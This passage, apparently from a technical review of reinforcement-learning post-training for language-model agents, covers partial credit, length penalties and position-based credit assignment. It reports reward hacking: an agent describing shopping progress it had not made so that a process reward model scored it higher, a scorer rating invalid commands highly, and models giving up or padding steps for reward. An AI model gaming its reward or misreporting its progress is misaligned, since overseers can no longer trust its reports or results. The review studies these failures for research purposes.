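| Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

Both remedies clearly prevent the collapse. The evidence that step scores then improve on the plain success reward is weaker, because the best gain in the table is less than one point. But Gao and colleagues found gains from the combination on nearly every measure across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

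### Partial credit for activity

A model that repairs software may fail every attempt at a difficult bug, and then its task reward is always zero. Partial credit for useful-looking actions gives it something to learn from. How strongly it learns depends on the training method. One common method, GRPO, makes several attempts at the same task and scores each attempt as

(reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

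Suppose repairing a bug earns a reward of 1, and editing a file and running the tests earn 0.1 each. In a group of eight failed attempts, four do both and earn 0.2, while the other four do neither and earn nothing. Their scores are +1 and −1 respectively, the same as if four attempts had repaired the bug and four had failed. So the model learns to edit files and run tests as strongly as it would have learned to repair the bug. Once all eight attempts do both but still fail to fix the bug, their rewards are equal and the learning signal disappears again.

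*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training on a small number of processors and is organised around failed runs. Reinforcement learning did not improve a 14-billion-parameter model's ability to fix bugs in whole code repositories. The first run collapsed and later runs were stable but taught the model nothing, so Verma switched to having it learn from a stronger model. When the reward is nonzero but the success rate stays flat, Verma recommends first checking whether the model can reach a solution at all. In another run, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

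One of Verma's remedies for rewards that rise while results get worse is to make the additional rewards depend on a correct answer. A failed attempt then can't earn extra reward for activity. But under a strict version of this rule, a model that never succeeds gets no partial credit, so it loses the training signal that partial credit was meant to provide.

A learned reward model can also reward the appearance of progress. Feng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RewardFlow*, used an existing process reward model to train an agent to shop on a simulated website. Across 100 updates, the average process score rose from 0.19 to 0.91, while the share of successful purchases fell from 3.89% to 0.56%. The reward model received the agent's thoughts and actions but not the earlier web pages, and the agent had begun to describe progress it hadn't made.

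A second scorer failed in a simulated household. The model issued 100 commands over four attempts, and the environment allowed none of them, but the scorer gave them an average raw score of 97.8. In the same situations, valid commands from the model released with that scorer averaged 0.19. These results come from single runs in which scorers were used with models they were not built for, so they show how badly a fixed scorer can fail but not how often.

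### Length penalties and giving up

Like a step penalty for a game agent, a length penalty gives a language model an incentive to end an episode early. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, each 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) subtracts 0.05, and a serious attempt takes 8,000 tokens. The attempt loses 0.4 in penalties, while a blank answer loses almost nothing, so trying is worthwhile only if the model succeeds more than 40% of the time. A model that succeeds 30% of the time earns more reward by giving up, but giving up also deprives it of practice, as it did the wolf.

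Applying the penalty only to correct answers avoids this. The same model then receives 0.6 on 30% of its attempts and 0 on the rest, averaging 0.18, which is better than giving up. The code-guessing reward in *ABBEL* follows a similar principle.

GRPO can amplify a tiny length penalty because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group of attempts. If two attempts at a problem both fail and lose 0.001 and 0.002 for length, their scores are +1 and −1, the same as for a success and a failure. On problems it can't yet solve, the model then learns only from length. Methods that subtract the group average without dividing by the standard deviation keep the penalty small.

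A length penalty can also fail to shorten solutions. Gao and colleagues took correct solutions and added nonsense steps or repeated an intermediate step. When process scores were summed, the padded solutions still had a higher return than the originals, even with a constant penalty per step. A meaningless step that scores 0.9 raises the return under any penalty smaller than 0.9. They tested this on constructed solutions and did not train a model with the penalty.

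In an early version of their method, Cheng and colleagues accidentally created something like a step penalty by subtracting the average step reward of the other attempts from the reward for every step. If that average was 0.2, a one-step response with a total reward of 0.8 was left with 0.6, while a four-step response with the same total was left with zero. The model learned to write its whole answer as a single, excessively long step, which reduced the number of steps but not the amount of text.

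A fixed limit does not reward failing quickly, because an attempt that fails at once and one that runs out of budget both get zero. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method of this kind, ThinkPrune, which gives no reward to responses longer than a target that changes during training. The survey's criticism is that such cut-offs do not penalise overly long or incorrect responses. The lack of a penalty helps when a model might otherwise learn to give up early, but the model cannot earn a reward on a problem whose solution exceeds the limit.

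The limit in *PACE* appears to have done no harm. The model chooses whether to make one, two, four or eight moves before looking at the puzzle again, and each choice uses one decision. Making many moves without looking is risky. In one Sokoban level, a version that always made four moves miscounted its pushes and drove a box into a corner on the third push. The trained model looked again after the risky push and solved the level in four decisions.

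The flexible model solved 3.1 percentage points more Sokoban levels than the version with the best fixed number of moves, and its episodes averaged 30.1 moves instead of 40.4. Its largest gain was 15.6 points, on a sliding puzzle. All these versions had the same limit, so the comparison shows that a model can learn to work well within a limit, but not how it would have done without one.

None of these experiments measures how often an ordinary length penalty makes a model give up. That would require training the same model with and without the penalty, then comparing accuracy and response length on problems that are easy or hard for it.

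### Credit from positions that attempts share

In Sokoban, a model can make nine good moves and then make the puzzle unsolvable on the tenth. GRPO penalizes all ten moves equally. Two methods from 2026 assign credit more precisely by using the positions that several attempts at the same puzzle often share.

RewardFlow combines the attempts into a map of positions and moves. A position has a potential of 0.9ᵈ, where d is the number of moves in the shortest route on the map to an observed success, or 0 if no route leads to success. Each move earns the resulting change in potential. From a position three moves from success, a correct move earns 0.81 − 0.729 = 0.081, and a move that locks the level earns −0.729.

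A locked position gets a potential of 0 without any solver, because no attempt can succeed from it. A solvable position also gets 0 if every attempt that reached it failed. When the program matches positions exactly, its map can overestimate the distance to success but never underestimate it. If all the attempts fail, every potential is 0 and the method gives no guidance.

Matching positions is harder in text. In the household tasks, a description may include the fact that the agent is holding an apple but omit that the apple has been washed. Treating washed and unwashed apples as the same state could create a false route to success. When Feng and colleagues removed the extra details that separate such states, success fell from 75.5% to 53.9%.

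Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, value a position by how often attempts succeed from it. Their method counts how often each move was made and where it led, then solves a set of linear equations for the discounted probability of success, V. V is 1 at success and 0 at failure, which includes running out of time. The credit for a move is Q − V, where Q is the move's value and V is the average value of the moves made from that position.

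Suppose eight attempts reach a position. Six push a box into a corner, and two move to a position with a value of 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.98, the good move has a value of 0.784 and the corner push has a value of 0. The average over the eight attempts is 0.196. Subtracting it from each value gives the good move a credit of 0.588 and the corner push a credit of −0.196.

Both methods then rescale the credits at each position, typically by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. When a position has only two distinct outcomes, both methods produce the same rescaled credits. In the example, both give the corner push about −0.58 and the good move about 1.73, so only the ranking of the two moves matters.

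The two methods can rank positions differently when one route is short but risky. Suppose one move leads to a position two moves from success, but only one attempt in five succeeds from there. Another move leads to a position from which every attempt succeeds in four moves. RewardFlow values these positions at 0.81 and 0.66, so it ranks the risky route higher. Ren and colleagues' method values them at about 0.19 and 0.92, so it ranks the safe route higher. A perfect player should take the short route, but a model that still makes many mistakes will enter fewer dead ends on the long one.

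### Is the credit potential-based?

Before rescaling, both methods come close to potential-based shaping. RewardFlow's rewards are undiscounted differences in a potential, so the intermediate potentials cancel when the rewards are summed over an attempt, but the final potential remains. It is 1 after a success, which works as a task reward, and 0 in a locked position, but it can be positive if time runs out in a promising position. In Ren and colleagues' method, Q − V is the average of 0.98V(s') − V(s) over the positions that follow a move. This is potential-based shaping with V as the potential and a task reward for success.

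The guarantee of policy invariance does not hold for the rewards the models train on. Each move receives only its own credit, so later rewards cannot cancel errors in the potential. The rescaling also changes the size of the differences from one position to the next, and both methods add a separate score for the whole attempt. They therefore depend on an accurate potential. Rebuilding the potential from real outcomes at each update helps, because a dead end cannot then keep a high value.

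Ren and colleagues instead prove that shifting the model's choices towards moves with higher credit cannot lower the discounted success rate within the process reconstructed from the recorded attempts. There are only eight attempts per task, so that process may differ considerably from the real environment.

### Results in Sokoban

Both teams trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on six-by-six boards, giving it the puzzle as an image. The table also includes two earlier methods. GiGPO compares the later results of different moves from the same position, and GraphGPO, like RewardFlow, uses the shortest route to success.

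| Method | Levels solved, Feng and colleagues | Levels solved, Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 22.9% | 46.5% |
| GiGPO | 19.8% | 76.6% |
| GraphGPO | – | 77.6% |
| RewardFlow | 49.5% | – |
| Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure | – | 82.8% |

The columns are not comparable. GiGPO solved almost four times as many levels in one study as in the other, so the training set-up mattered more than most differences between methods. Ren and colleagues trained for 150 updates instead of 100, with twice as many puzzles per update.

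In each study, the new method is well ahead of GRPO. RewardFlow also solved 67.4% of levels with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 37.8% for the best alternative. However, Feng and colleagues measured spread by repeatedly testing the same trained models, so it does not show how much results would vary between training runs. Ren and colleagues' method leads GraphGPO by about 5 points, with standard deviations of 2.3 and 2.9 points across three seeds, so this lead is less certain than its lead over GRPO.

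The studies' results differ on how well step credit works alone. In household tasks, a model trained only on RewardFlow's step credit succeeded 7.0% of the time, compared with 59.4% for credit based on whole attempts and 75.5% for both. In Ren and colleagues' version of these tasks, with a smaller model, step credit alone reached 95.3% and the combination 96.1%. Both papers mainly report success rates rather than counts of locked levels, so better avoidance of dead ends likely explains the Sokoban gains, but this was not measured.

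Ren and colleagues also list related methods from 2026. One, by Fan and Liu, derives credit from state potentials. Another, G2PO, adds the change in estimated value to the reward for a move, and this sum has the same form as a potential-based shaped reward.

### Letting the model go back

*Travel Back to Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a "rewind" command that restores an earlier state of the environment. The agent keeps a short note about what went wrong, so a dead end wastes time but no longer ruins the task.

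Rewinding did little to help models that had not learned to use it. An untrained model solved 6.0% of Sokoban levels without the rewind command and 5.5% with it. After training, success in MineSweeper rose from 58.8% to 63.5% with rewinding. It reached 95.3% when the agent could make up to three attempts guided by its notes, compared with 70.8% for the best competing method with three attempts.

During training, Ye and colleagues reward the text of the notes according to the agent's progress after rewinding minus its progress on the abandoned route. They reward the moves separately, because otherwise an agent could increase its reward by playing badly, rewinding and then playing well. The method requires an environment that can restore an earlier state, which is easy in a game or a copy of a file system but impossible once an agent has sent an email.
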